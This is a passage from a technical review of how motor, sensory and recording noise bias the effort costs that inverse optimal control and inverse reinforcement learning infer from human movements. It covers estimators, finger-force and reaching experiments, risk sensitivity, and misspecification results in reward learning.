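The left side is the cost that the demonstrator wastes, and it is zero only if the command is optimal for that p. The analyst averages it over the recordings and chooses the p that makes it smallest. The term u² doesn't contain p, so the analyst can drop it and needs no record of the commands. In the example the average of x² is 1 and the average of x′² is 0.04, which leaves

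0.04p − p/(1 + p).

This curve has a single minimum, at p = 4, so the effort weight relative to accuracy is 0.25.

Noise is easy to correct in this form because the data enter only as average squares. Camera errors of variance 0.25 raise the two averages from 1 and 0.04 to 1.25 and 0.29, so the analyst subtracts 0.25 from each. If the muscles add an error of constant variance, the analyst also subtracts that variance from the second average. For longer movements, matrices replace the numbers. The backward recursion for the remaining cost is not linear in the unknown matrices, so Zhang and Ringh relax it to a matrix inequality, which keeps the problem convex. They prove that the estimate converges to the true cost.

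Their model allows demonstrations of different lengths and a cost that rewards some deviations instead of penalising them. In *Statistically Consistent Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Tracking with Random Time Horizon*, Zhang, Ringh and colleagues (2022) allow the cost to change over time as a target moves, and show that the true parameters are the only solution if the averages are known exactly.

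The guarantees assume that the analyst knows the dynamics and the covariances of both noises, that the demonstrator sees the true state exactly, and that starting states vary in every direction, including velocity. People in reaching experiments, however, usually start from rest. Zhang and Ringh also fix the effort matrix at the identity. With one command this only sets the scale of the cost function, but with several it assumes that the demonstrator weights effort equally across them, so the method cannot detect, for example, a preference for using the elbow less.

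### When two costs give the same gain

These methods recover either the cost or only the feedback gain, depending on how long the task lasts. Zhang and colleagues prove that only one state cost produces a given sequence of gains if the movement has a fixed duration, the effort matrix is known, the final state has no separate cost, and the movement has at least two more time points than the state has components. For a hand described by position and velocity, four time points are enough in principle. Zhang and colleagues also prove that their cost estimate is consistent when the recordings contain additive zero-mean noise.

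Zhang and Ringh (2023) consider a demonstrator who keeps correcting indefinitely and minimises the average cost per step, so the gain is the same at every step. They prove that their estimate of the gain is consistent, but that the gain generally does not determine a unique cost, even with the effort matrix fixed. If the state has more components than the command and the true cost penalises every kind of deviation, other costs always fit equally well.

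One of their examples, read as a movement, has a command that changes the hand's velocity and a velocity that changes its position one step later. The true cost penalises squared position and squared command. Now add the term

α(v² + 2xv),

where x is the position, v the velocity and α a number between 0 and 1. Since the next position is x + v, the added term equals α times the next squared position minus α times the present one. Over many steps these differences cancel except for the first and last positions, so the average cost per step doesn't change. A demonstrator who minds velocity in this way moves exactly like one who doesn't, and no amount of data can tell them apart.

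In a reach of limited duration, the last position doesn't cancel, so the extra term changes the final commands and the analyst can detect it. But the evidence comes mainly from the last few steps. Zhang and Ringh suspect that this may explain numerical difficulties they had with long movements of fixed duration. Allowing only squared features removes this particular ambiguity by assumption, because it excludes the product of position and velocity.

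The gain is sufficient for prediction. Zhang and Ringh tested their estimator on a simulated patient who turns a crank to move a pointer on a screen. The average error in the gain was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of movements, so four times as many movements roughly halved the error. Their largest data sets contained 50,000 movements of six seconds each, which would take a real patient more than 80 hours.

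### Occupation measures and corrected moments

Wang and colleagues extend convex estimation to nonlinear dynamics. They assume the demonstrator minimises costs over unlimited time, with later costs discounted. They describe its behaviour by an *occupation measure*, the share of discounted time spent in each combination of state and command. The expected total cost is proportional to the average cost over this measure, so it is linear in the measure even when the dynamics are nonlinear. This keeps the estimation problem convex.

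The wasted cost of a command in a given state is the cost of the command plus the discounted cost expected afterwards, minus the lowest cost achievable from that state. The method looks for weights, and a function giving that lowest cost, that minimise the average wasted cost over the demonstrator's behaviour without letting it be negative for any state and command. It also requires the wasted cost summed over all possible states and commands to be at least 1, which excludes the all-zero solution.

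A computer can't search over arbitrary functions, so Wang and colleagues approximate them with polynomials. The average waste then depends on the data only through *moments*, the averages of powers and products of the states and commands.

Recording noise changes the moments predictably. In the one-step reach with a camera error of 0.1, subtracting the noise variance of 0.01 from the average squared recording gives 0.64, the square of the true reach. Even the regression on the optimality condition gives 0.25 when all its averages are corrected this way, whichever weight the analyst fixes.

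Higher moments need more elaborate corrections. The average fourth power of the recordings is 0.448 instead of 0.410, and correcting it requires the noise's fourth moment as well as its variance. Each true moment depends on the recorded moment of the same order, the lower true moments and the noise, so the analyst can solve for them in order, starting with the lowest. Wang and colleagues add a second set of equations, derived from the dynamics, that relates the moments at one step to those at the next, and then find the moments that best satisfy both sets.

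One simulation used a linear system with position, velocity and one command. It covered 100 random sets of three weights, with 256 trajectories for each set and noise of 0.05 on states and commands. With the weights scaled to unit length, the errors in the two state weights averaged less than 0.001, with standard deviations of 0.0065 and 0.0115. The histogram of these errors leaves out the most extreme 2 per cent.

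In the nonlinear test, the task was to control the temperature of an object that loses heat by convection and radiation. With 512 trajectories, the average error in two weights, again scaled to unit length, was about 0.02 at all three noise levels. Such an error would turn an effort weight of 0.25 into 0.23 or 0.27. Adding more trajectories alone reduced the error little, because the polynomials had become its main source. Higher-degree polynomials reduced the error when data were plentiful but made little difference when data were scarce.

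In their main theorem, Wang and colleagues prove that the demonstrator's average suboptimality under the inferred cost goes to zero as the data and the polynomial degrees grow. The observed behaviour is then optimal, in the limit, for the inferred cost, but it may also be optimal for costs other than the true one. The theorem therefore does not establish their conclusion that the estimated cost converges to the true cost.

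The method also needs recordings of the commands. Commands reconstructed from a person's movement contain muscle errors that grow with the size of the command, but Wang and colleagues assume that recording noise does not depend on the command's size.

### When the noise model is wrong

None of these studies tested what happens when the analyst assumes the wrong noise. Wang and colleagues call part of their estimator "misspecified", but they mean the polynomial approximation, and they take the noise distribution as known. The displaced hand example suggests how a wrong noise assumption would affect an estimator like Zhang and Ringh's. The true effort weight is 0.25 in every row.

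| Situation | Inferred effort weight |
|---|---|
| Camera error of 0.5, correctly specified | 0.25 |
| Camera error of 0.5, ignored | 0.93 |
| Camera error of 0.5, specified as 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Camera error of 0.5, specified as 0.55 | 0 |
| Muscle noise of 30% of the command, ignored | 0.51 |
| The same muscle noise, entered as constant noise of the right average size | 0.34 |
| Demonstrator's sensory noise, as in the earlier example (K = 0.75) | 1.12 |

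A 10 per cent error in the assumed camera noise can lead the estimator to infer either a marked dislike of effort or none. The estimator subtracts the camera variance of 0.25 from the average squared displacement and infers the demonstrator's accuracy from the remaining 0.04. If the analyst subtracts too much, the remainder is negative and the estimated accuracy weight grows without limit. Zhang and Ringh keep the search within fixed bounds, partly because random variation in a finite data set can cause the same failure.

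A camera error half the size of the pushes is much larger than a laboratory would accept. With an error of 0.1, ignoring it gives an estimate of 0.29. The effect of the error depends on its size relative to the displacement that remains after the demonstrator's correction, so recording a skilled demonstrator, who leaves less displacement, requires a better camera than recording a clumsy one.

Other ways of using the same recordings are less sensitive to the assumed noise level. The camera's errors at the start and end are independent, so they average out in the mean product of the two positions. An analyst who divides this mean product by the corrected mean square of the starting position, and assumes a camera error of 0.45, infers an effort weight of 0.24. The convex estimator optimises reliably and does not need the commands, but it is more sensitive to the assumed noise level.

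Correcting for camera noise doesn't help in the last three rows of the table, where the distortion comes from the demonstrator. Even when the analyst accounts for the scatter from muscle noise, the estimate is 0.34 because the demonstrator planned for that noise. With sensory noise, the demonstrator under-corrects and also adds scatter, and both lead the estimator to infer indifference to accuracy. More data would reduce the variance of these estimates but not their bias.

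Trajectory matching and the joint estimate of Rickenbach and colleagues are both limited to finding the weights under which the average movement would be optimal for a demonstrator without noise. The joint estimate also treats error corrections as noise. If the first command of a reach is too strong and the second is weaker to compensate, the model counts both as random departures from the ideal sequence. The average still leads to the right weights when the dynamics are linear and the noise is additive, but the method discards the information about costs in the correction. The estimators of Zhang and Ringh and of Wang and colleagues do model feedback, but they assume that the demonstrator acts on the true state.

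Rickenbach and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Zhang and Ringh all tested their estimators on simulated demonstrators. The glucose model uses a real patient's physiological parameters, but its insulin doses come from a simulated controller. Human recordings would test these methods against errors that the simulations lack, such as those from markers sliding over skin, which depend on posture and persist from frame to frame. Wang and colleagues suggest calibrating the sensor, which an analyst can do by filming a stationary marker, but that misses the errors from sliding. It also doesn't measure motor noise, which Zhang and Ringh's estimators need as well.

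## Experiments that separate noise from effort in people

To find out how much of a person's apparent dislike of effort comes from motor noise, the experimenter needs an experiment on that person. The experimenter can measure their noise in a separate task, have them repeat a movement many times, disturb their hand or their view of it, or change the noise while keeping the payoff fixed.

### Sharing a force between two fingers

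In the one-step reach, an analyst can infer only the sum of the effort weight and the noise penalty, r + qσ², from the average movement. Using a second hand with a different noise level can separate the two. If the demonstrator covers the distance by moving both hands at once, one with σ = 0.3 and the other with σ = 0.6, then with q = 1 and r = 0.25 the penalties on the two squared commands are 0.34 and 0.61. The best plan divides the distance in inverse proportion to these penalties, so the steadier hand covers 64 per cent of it. That hand would cover 80 per cent if the demonstrator didn't mind effort, and half if the demonstrator ignored the noise. An analyst who has measured each hand's noise can calculate the effort weight from how the distance is divided.

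O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009), in *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, used finger presses to separate the effects of noise and effort on coordination. Fifteen students pressed on two force sensors, using the index or little finger of each hand, and tried to hold the total force at 4, 8, 12 or 16 newtons for seven seconds. Smaller squared errors earned more points. In separate blocks, the students pressed with one finger at a time so that the researchers could measure each finger's noise as a share of its force. The average ranged from 0.82 per cent for the right index finger to 1.61 per cent for the left little finger. The researchers also measured each finger's maximum force, because people may judge effort relative to strength.

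The group averages imply quite different ways of sharing the force, depending on what people minimise.

| Pair of fingers | Share of the force on | Noise only | Effort relative to strength only | Absolute effort only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left little, right index | Right index | 79% | 81% | 50% |
| Left index, right little | Left index | 58% | 75% | 50% |
| Both index fingers | Right index | 65% | 54% | 50% |
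| Both little fingers | Right little | 60% | 56% | 50% |

Participants pressed harder with the index finger than with the little finger, but they shared the force much more evenly than noise alone would predict. When O'Sullivan and colleagues fitted a cost with all three terms, absolute effort had by far the largest weight. Variability accounted for only about 13 per cent of the cost, roughly one-seventh as much as effort. A model without the variability term fitted clearly worse, so participants apparently allowed for their noise.

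Each term is scaled so that its weight equals its average share of the penalty on squared force. An analyst who left out the noise would therefore overstate the effort weight by about 15 per cent in this task. The fitted model predicts that people stop 0.065 per cent short of the target force, which corresponds to a combined penalty of about 0.0013 per finger when the accuracy weight is 1. Effort contributes roughly 0.0011 of this and noise 0.0002. The observed undershoot averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.34 per cent, so an analyst looking only at the total force could not have detected either penalty.

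The 13 per cent figure applies to steady finger pressing with about 1 per cent noise. The noise penalty grows with the square of the noise level, so if the same people had three times the noise and the same costs, noise would make up 57 per cent of the total penalty.

The large effort share could also come from a habit of splitting force evenly, because minimising absolute effort produces the same even split for every pair of fingers. The habit would have reduced participants' precision only slightly, since their chosen split should have raised the standard deviation of the total force by only 7.2 per cent above the lowest achievable value. Some of the fitted effort weight may therefore reflect indifference to how the force was split.

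The calculation assumes that the two fingers' errors are independent, which O'Sullivan and colleagues tested. In the shared task the forces had a correlation of −0.28, as feedback control predicts when only the sum matters and errors in the difference go uncorrected. When four people matched a separate target with each finger, the correlation was 0.02. Participants also shared low forces more evenly between the fingers. That fits planning for noise, because a finger's noise rises less steeply with force when forces are low.

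Kolossiatis, Charalambous and Burdet (2016), in *How Variability and Effort Determine Coordination at Large Forces*, repeated the task with 14 people and forces of up to 28 newtons. Absolute effort again dominated at low forces, but from about 20 newtons, effort relative to strength counted just as much. The weight on variability stayed small at all forces, although including it still improved the fit. The effort cost therefore changed with force, and an analyst who assumed it was fixed could mistake the change for an effect of noise.

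The same fingers were noisier in this second group. The right index finger's noise averaged 1.62 per cent, twice the earlier figure, so its noise penalty would be four times as large. If people valued accuracy as before, noise should have made up a larger share of the cost, but it didn't. Kolossiatis and colleagues suggest that slightly different equipment or individual differences may explain the higher noise. Their main analysis paired the left little finger with the right index finger, which is both stronger and less noisy. The division of the cost between noise and strength is therefore less certain than the finding that absolute effort matters less at high forces.

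### Repeating movements at different speeds

By having a person repeat movements, an experimenter can measure how their scatter depends on speed, then check whether the person chooses the speed with the least scatter. Van Beers (2008), in *Saccadic Eye Movements Minimize the Consequences of Motor Noise*, explains that such a speed exists because noise that grows with the motor command increases scatter in fast movements, while constant noise accumulates over time and increases scatter in slow ones. Minimising the resulting scatter accounted for how long eye movements last and the paths they follow, without an effort cost.

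Arms appear to be different. In *The duration of reaching movement is longer than predicted by minimum variance* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2016), people reached without seeing their hand at a fast, medium, slow or freely chosen pace. Their endpoints scattered least at the medium pace, but they preferred to move more slowly than that. Wang, Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a compromise between variance and effort. The comparison uses the measured scatter in each condition, so it needs no assumption about the form of the noise, but it does assume that people know which pace makes them most accurate. Someone who overestimated how much noise speed adds would also move more slowly than their most accurate pace.

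People use substantial metabolic energy while learning a new reaching task and less as they adapt (Wong et al., 2021), which is separate evidence that effort matters in reaching. An analyst could estimate effort from oxygen consumption rather than from the movement itself, just as pressing with one finger gave an estimate of noise.

Repeated movements can also show where the scatter arises. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* distinguishes jitter in the timing of a planned path from noise in the motor command. Timing jitter shifts the hand immediately, whereas command noise passes through the mechanics of the arm, so its effect builds up during the movement. To separate them, the analyst needs the variance at every moment, not just at the end.

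An analyst also can't assume that a noise estimate from one movement applies to another. Sun, Li and Landy (2026) report in *Variability of visually guided reaches depends on reach distance and duration* that both distance and duration affect the scatter, so calibration reaches should cover the same distances and durations as the movements being studied.

### Disturbing the hand and blurring the view

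When something pushes the hand off course, the size of the correction reveals only the product of the feedback gain and K, the fraction of a sensory discrepancy that the person treats as real. Changing the quality of vision can separate the two, because blur lowers K but does not change the gain when the noise is additive.

The demonstrator with K = 0.75 and a gain of 0.8 corrects 0.6 of each push. If the experimenter uses blur to double the standard deviation of the visual error, K falls to 0.43 and the correction to 0.34. An analyst who knows that the blur quadrupled the error variance can recover the gain of 0.8, and so the effort weight of 0.25, from the two corrections. An analyst who thought the blur had only tripled the variance would get a gain of 0.96 and an effort weight of 0.04. The experiment therefore needs a separate measurement of how the blur affects vision.

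*Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching* supports this separation with experiments that displaced the cursor during a reach. Movement speed mainly affected the control gains, and visual uncertainty mainly affected the state estimate. The model assumes additive noise, so its filter and gain are independent by construction. In simulations with signal-dependent noise, speed and visual uncertainty interacted only slightly in their effect on the gains.

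Experimenters can also measure a person's sense of hand position directly. In *Sensorimotor confidence during explicit motor adaptation*, participants aim straight at a target and then judge which way the hand went. The paper models their judgments as combining a noisy feeling of the movement with the knowledge that their reaches usually go near the target, and it estimates motor noise and position-sense noise for each person. *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence* uses the same approach. Both papers study how confident people are in their movements, but their noise estimates could also serve as fixed values or priors when fitting movement costs. The estimates assume that each person knows how variable their own reaches are. An analyst also needs to know this variability before correcting an effort weight for noise.

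Noise measured separately does not always match the noise inferred by the model. Straub and Rothkopf found that the separately measured value for visual noise was lower than the inferred one. If an analyst fixed the noise at the measured value, other parameters would have to account for the difference, possibly including the cost of moving.

### The cost of an error

All the calculations so far assume that people penalize squared error. Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, tested this assumption with 24 people who used electrical signals from their forearm muscles to keep a cursor on a moving line. The experimenters displayed the cursor at random offsets from its true position, drawn from a skewed distribution whose standard deviation was about 1.5 times that of the person's own noise.

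Skewed noise reveals the cost function because its mean, median and mode differ. To minimize squared error, a person should place the mean on the target. Minimizing absolute error instead requires placing the median there, and maximizing hits requires placing the mode there. Sensinger and colleagues varied the skewness and compared people's shifts in aim with the best shifts under six candidate costs. The other three costs were a power of the error, an inverted bell curve that flattens for large errors, and a mixture of linear and squared error.

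People's shifts fell between the predictions for linear and squared error. All three adjustable cost functions fitted well, and the median best-fitting power across participants was 1.69 (interquartile range 1.53 to 1.78). Körding and Wolpert had found 1.67 in a 2004 pointing task with much less noise. The inverted bell curve had to be more than eight times as wide as in the earlier study, so only the power function generalized across noise levels.

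This comparison is between two experiments. Sensinger and colleagues varied the skewness from trial to trial but not the overall amount of noise. They describe their control signal as two orders of magnitude noisier than the earlier one, although their errors (0.75 to 1.13 centimetres, against 0.025 centimetres) give a factor of 30 to 45. The tasks and the means of control also differed, so the agreement between the exponents is more impressive, but a disagreement would have been hard to interpret.

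If error costs rise with the power 1.69 instead of 2, and effort costs with the squared command, a noise-free reach that covers 0.8 of a unit distance implies an effort weight of 0.35 instead of 0.25. The lower exponent also helps separate effort from muscle noise. With squared error, both shorten reaches by the same fraction at every distance. With the power 1.69, proportional muscle noise alone still does so, but effort shortens long reaches by a larger fraction. In the noise-free example, doubling the distance would lower the fraction covered from 0.80 to 0.75. This test assumes that effort cost is exactly quadratic, which the finger experiments give some reason to doubt.

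Sensinger and colleagues warn that their method depends on the assumption that people behave optimally. If people control the cursor suboptimally, a method that assumes an optimal controller will reconstruct a cost function different from their own. They also note that people may respond differently to noise added by an experimenter than to their own errors, and may become more averse to risk when outcomes are uncertain.

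### Changing the noise with the payoff fixed

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010) studied risk directly in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*. Six people steered a virtual ball towards the centre of a line 15 centimetres away. The ball took one second to arrive, while random forces pushed it sideways. Participants applied a force to the ball by moving their hand left or right. They tried to minimise an on-screen score that combined the squared final error with the accumulated squared force. The experimenters set this cost themselves, so they did not have to infer it.

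The experiment combined two noise levels with two penalties for applying force, and the analysis used the last 250 trials of each of the four conditions. Without steering, the final error would have been five times as large at the high noise level as at the low one. The feedback gain was estimated by regressing the force late in the movement on the ball's position and velocity 150 milliseconds earlier.

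A controller that minimises the average cost should have the same gain at both noise levels, since the noise is additive. But the gain on position rose with the noise, significantly for five of the six people when the cost on force was low and for four when it was high. Force also made up a larger share of the total cost when the noise was high. The gain on velocity did not change significantly, but the model predicted only a small change.

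Nagengast and colleagues attribute the result to *risk aversion*, meaning that people dislike variability in the cost as well as a high average. Suppose the demonstrator in the displaced-hand example sees perfectly and minimises the average cost plus a quarter of its variance, and that an outside disturbance adds random error to the hand's final position.

| Standard deviation of the disturbance | Best gain | Effort weight inferred if the analyst assumes indifference to risk |
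|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.125 |

The risk-averse demonstrator corrects more strongly when the outcome is uncertain, because a smaller remaining displacement makes the cost less variable. To an analyst who ignores risk, the demonstrator seems to mind effort less as noise rises, whereas muscle noise and poor perception make a person seem to mind it more. Knowing the noise level doesn't help, because a risk-neutral model with additive noise predicts the same gain at every level. Fitting one effort weight to both conditions would treat the difference as fitting error and miss a real preference. The analyst should instead estimate the attitude to risk along with the effort weight, which is possible with data from two noise levels under the same payoff.

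Nagengast and colleagues checked three other explanations. Participants who started with different mappings from hand to force behaved alike, which argues against incomplete adaptation. They also weren't trying to make the ball hit the line at a right angle, since their steering made such hits less common. Simulated risk-neutral controllers with sensory noise and a delay kept nearly the same gains at both noise levels, so these probably don't explain the behavior either.

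The experimenters changed the mapping between hand position and force so that the hand moved over a similar range at both noise levels. If participants disliked moving the hand as well as losing points, that dislike would have counted differently in the two conditions and could still have changed the gain.

The result also depends on how people valued points. Nagengast and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes to risk always depend on the scale used to measure outcomes. An error cost that rose faster than the square of the error would produce similar behaviour. The power of 1.69 found in the tracking study would produce the reverse, with a fivefold increase in noise lowering the gain for small displacements from 0.80 to about 0.71. The two experiments may differ because Nagengast and colleagues displayed a squared penalty on the screen, whereas Sensinger and colleagues asked people only to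 stay close to the line.

### Energy and smoothness in a reach to a bar

Most fits to human reaching use none of these controls. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) asked 20 people to close their eyes and touch a vertical bar at any height. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures. They then searched combinations of eight candidate costs, solving the control problem for each, to find the one whose movement best matched the person's average path. For one typical participant, mechanical energy contributed 58 per cent of the total cost and angular acceleration 28 per cent. Across the group, energy contributed about 40 per cent and joint smoothness about 35 per cent.

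Recording noise probably explains little of the smoothness cost. Berret and colleagues matched positions averaged over repeated reaches and did not differentiate them. Their filter would reduce a fluctuation at 5 cycles a second by only about 0.1 per cent, and a reach lasting 0.7 seconds consists mostly of slower motion.

The data are much less informative about motor noise that participants anticipated. Berret and colleagues left out stochastic models, including minimum variance, because these did not fit their deterministic framework. Angular acceleration is a likely substitute for minimum variance, since large accelerations need large commands, which cause large errors.

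In the simplest version of this explanation, noise acts as a penalty on squared commands. The candidate costs included an effort cost of that form, which should have absorbed the penalty, yet it contributed almost nothing. But errors along the bar are harmless in this task, so noise would penalise only commands that could make the finger miss the bar, whereas the effort cost treats all commands alike. An analyst could test the noise explanation by fitting a stochastic model to the scatter in the same recordings. The endpoints varied three times as much along the bar as in depth, which is the pattern an optimal controller would produce.

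Two participants varied far more than the others, and one of them explored the whole bar. The fit gave both no energy cost. Berret and colleagues suggest that these two were not optimising the same cost as the rest, since reaching to points all along the bar wastes energy. It is at least as plausible that the missing energy cost is an artefact of averaging. If a person reaches sometimes to a high point and sometimes to a low one, the average is a path to the middle that they may never have taken, and the method is then used to find a cost under which that path is best. The fits for these two were among the worst in the group, with errors of just over 6 centimetres.

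### Recent fits to people

*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds a penalty on acceleration in human reaching, and links it to the need to reduce signal-dependent noise. Its fitted weights change during the movement, which it presents as evidence that people's costs vary over time. It attributes an increase in the weights towards the end to stabilising the endpoint.

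Noise could produce the same pattern even if the costs were constant. In the two-step reach, the costs were constant, but a noise-free analysis implied a higher effort weight for the last command than for the first. Repeating the reaches with a different amount of muscle noise would help distinguish the explanations. One way to change the noise is to send the arm's commands through a noisier device, such as the muscle-signal interface in the tracking study, though people would need time to learn the new noise.

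*Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* (2024) estimates cost weights and noise levels together from people's trajectories. It uses them to design an automatic partner that preserves a person's natural variability. A good prediction of the average and spread of the trajectories may be enough for that purpose, but it does not show that the weights are right, as simulations by Karg and colleagues showed. A few minutes of pressing or reaching in a separate noise task, before the main recording, would let the analyst check the fitted noise against a value measured in the same person.

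## When a noise-laden cost does harm

An analyst who ignores motor noise infers an effort weight that is too high. In the one-step reach with muscle noise of σ = 0.5, the demonstrator sends a command of 0.667 and the analyst infers an effort weight of 0.5 instead of 0.25. For some purposes, the wrong weight still works as well as the right one.

### The case for an effective cost

For each unit of squared command, the inflated weight of 0.5 is the sum of this demonstrator's effort cost and the expected penalty for muscle error. One could reasonably call it the person's *effective cost* of a command, and it correctly predicts the average reach at every target distance.

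*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for inferring rewards. The inferred preferences only have to help a machine reproduce the behaviour in imitation learning, but in preference elicitation they have to be the person's actual preferences. An effective cost can be good enough for imitation as long as the conditions stay the same.

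Using a prediction may change the conditions it depends on. Karg and colleagues suggest that a machine could use a person's predicted variability to help them move more accurately through an intermediate target. Such help would reduce the person's errors. If it halved the muscle errors in the one-step reach, the person's best command would rise to 0.762, but the effective cost would still predict 0.667.

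### Counting the noise twice

Schultheis and colleagues list training humanoid robots and transferring costs to related tasks among the possible uses of inferred costs. Suppose a robot without motor noise receives the effort weight of 0.5. It aims at 0.667, but under the demonstrator's true weights it should aim at 0.8. The robot copies caution that the demonstrator needed only because of motor noise. Under the true weights, its reach has a cost of 0.222 instead of 0.200.

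A robot with the same noise as the demonstrator should aim at 0.667, as the demonstrator does. But if the robot plans for its noise, it adds a noise penalty of 0.25 to an inferred weight that already includes one, and aims at 0.571. This raises its expected cost by 4 per cent. A planner that ignored noise would aim at 0.667, because the analyst also ignored noise when inferring the weight, and the two errors would cancel. An engineer who changed the planner to account for noise would therefore see the robot perform worse, and might blame the planner instead of the inferred weight.

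The effective cost also fails when the person's own circumstances change, and the error can go either way.

| Situation | Correct reach | Reach predicted from the effective cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same task | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Robot without noise | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| Robot with the same noise, which it plans for | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| Same person, accuracy four times as important | 0.762 | 0.889 |
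| Same person, noise down to σ = 0.3 | 0.746 | 0.667 |
| Same person, dislike of effort halved | 0.727 | 0.800 |

The fourth row shows what happens when the task changes. The noise penalty, qσ², grows with the importance of accuracy, q, while the effort weight stays fixed. Raising q from 1 to 4 therefore raises the total weight on the squared command from 0.5 to 1.25. An analyst who treats 0.5 as a fixed preference will expect the person to aim much closer to the target than they will. However much accuracy matters, this person should never aim beyond 0.8, because a larger command would add more error than it removed.

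The last two rows could describe a recovering patient. If the patient's noise falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the inferred effort weight falls from 0.50 to 0.34, and a clinician might conclude that the patient has become more willing to make an effort. If fatigue made the patient's movements noisier, the inferred weight would rise instead. Changes in noise and in the true effort weight can also hide each other. If the true weight rose from 0.25 to 0.41 while the noise fell to 0.3, the inferred weight would stay at 0.50, and the clinician would see no change in a patient who had become steadier but less motivated.

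The effective cost also leads to wrong predictions about treatment. Halving the patient's dislike of effort lengthens the reach to only 0.727, because it leaves the noise penalty unchanged. A clinician who assumed the treatment would halve the whole effective cost would expect 0.8, and might judge a fully successful treatment a partial failure.

Loss of sensation could change the patient's strategy. In simulations of muscle control, *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* finds that the best strategy is to correct errors through feedback when sensory noise is low, but to tense opposing muscles together when noise is high and feedback is nearly useless. Tensing opposing muscles stabilises the body without relying on feedback. An analyst who left out sensory noise would see muscle effort that produces no movement, and might infer that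 the patient prefers to be stiff. With clearer sensory feedback the patient should relax, but the inferred preference would predict that they stay stiff.

Noise distorts comparisons between people in the same ways. If older people have noisier muscles than younger people, a study that ignored noise could report that dislike of effort increases with age even if preferences do not change.

People with different preferences can also reach the same distance on average. Someone with an effort weight of 0.41 and σ = 0.3 reaches 0.667 on average, as does the demonstrator with a weight of 0.25 and σ = 0.5. Only their scatter differs, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.333. If both operated a noise-free robotic arm that took the same effort, the first would want it to stop at 0.709 and the second at 0.8.

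### The same mistake in learning rewards from people

Researchers who train machines to infer people's rewards from their behaviour have studied a more general version of this problem. They call the assumed link between a person's rewards and actions a *human model*. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. A model that leaves out a person's motor noise is also a human model, but an incorrect one.

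Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) explain in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that people infer rewards because a machine can optimise them in environments with different dynamics or starting points. A machine that only had to act in the original conditions could copy the person's behaviour directly. Predicting well in the original conditions is therefore not enough to justify a noise-laden cost, because the main reason for inferring a cost is to use it in other conditions.

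Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who plan well but misunderstand how their actions affect the world. In a simulated grid world, a standard maximum causal entropy method learned the wrong rewards from a demonstrator with this kind of misunderstanding, because it assumes that the demonstrator knows the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues first estimated the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks with known rewards, then used those beliefs to infer unknown rewards accurately. Estimating beliefs and rewards together from the same behaviour worked much less well.

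Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. They behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and they crashed less often when a program corrected for this belief. This supports the estimate of their beliefs, but it does not test whether the method recovers people's rewards. The players chose from six discrete actions, and the model did not include motor noise.

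The same approach could work for noise. An experimenter could use tasks with known payoffs to estimate how much noise a person plans for, then hold that estimate fixed when inferring costs in other tasks. Measuring muscle noise directly would miss any mistake the person makes about their own noise.

When inferring costs, knowing what kind of mistakes people make may matter more than whether they make any. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared reward inference using the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. In both randomly generated decision problems and a driving task, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality did. Motor noise behaves similarly in the one-step reach, where the average reach gives the correct effort weight if the analyst knows that the demonstrator plans for σ = 0.5.

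### How much damage a small modelling error can do

Theorists disagree about how much a slightly wrong human model matters. Hong and colleagues prove that, with continuous actions, the squared error in the inferred reward parameters can exceed half its maximum even when the human model is arbitrarily close to the truth. Their proof uses an artificial demonstrator whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, a pattern that muscle noise is unlikely to produce.

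They also prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the divergence between the assumed model and the real behaviour, provided that the logarithm of an action's probability is a strongly concave function of those parameters in both. In their experiments, more accurate human models gave more accurate reward estimates. The experiments included a version of Lunar Lander with continuous thrust, where the simulated pilot misjudged the engine's power, and a version with discrete actions based on 10 people's play. None of the experiments included noise that grows with the command.

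The concavity condition can fail even in a simple reach. If the analyst assumes that commands scatter around 1/(1 + r) with a fixed standard deviation, the log-probability of a recorded command is concave in r only when the intended reach is more than two-thirds of the recorded one. An intended reach of 0.8 and a recorded command of 1.3 violate the condition. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the effort weight here, although the actual error, 0.25 at σ = 0.5, is finite and easy to calculate.

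Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when the inferred reward is guaranteed to rank all ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward. With the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, this guarantee holds if the analyst is wrong only about how random the person is overall, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. This matches the maximum entropy estimate in the one-step reach, where doubling unplanned scatter changes the size of the weights but not their ratio, while noise that the demonstrator plans for changes the ratio.

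Their 2024 paper measures how far apart two rewards are, and finds that even a tiny error in the assumed dynamics removes any useful guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. This happens because rewards for random outcomes can cancel. Suppose a command is equally likely to leave the hand to the left or the right of the target. Adding 100 to the reward for the left and subtracting 100 from the reward for the right changes nothing on average, so behaviour can't rule out this change. But if the real chances are 51 and 49 per cent, the same change adds 2 on average, and a larger one would add more. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same argument and suggests that it applies to most behavioural models.

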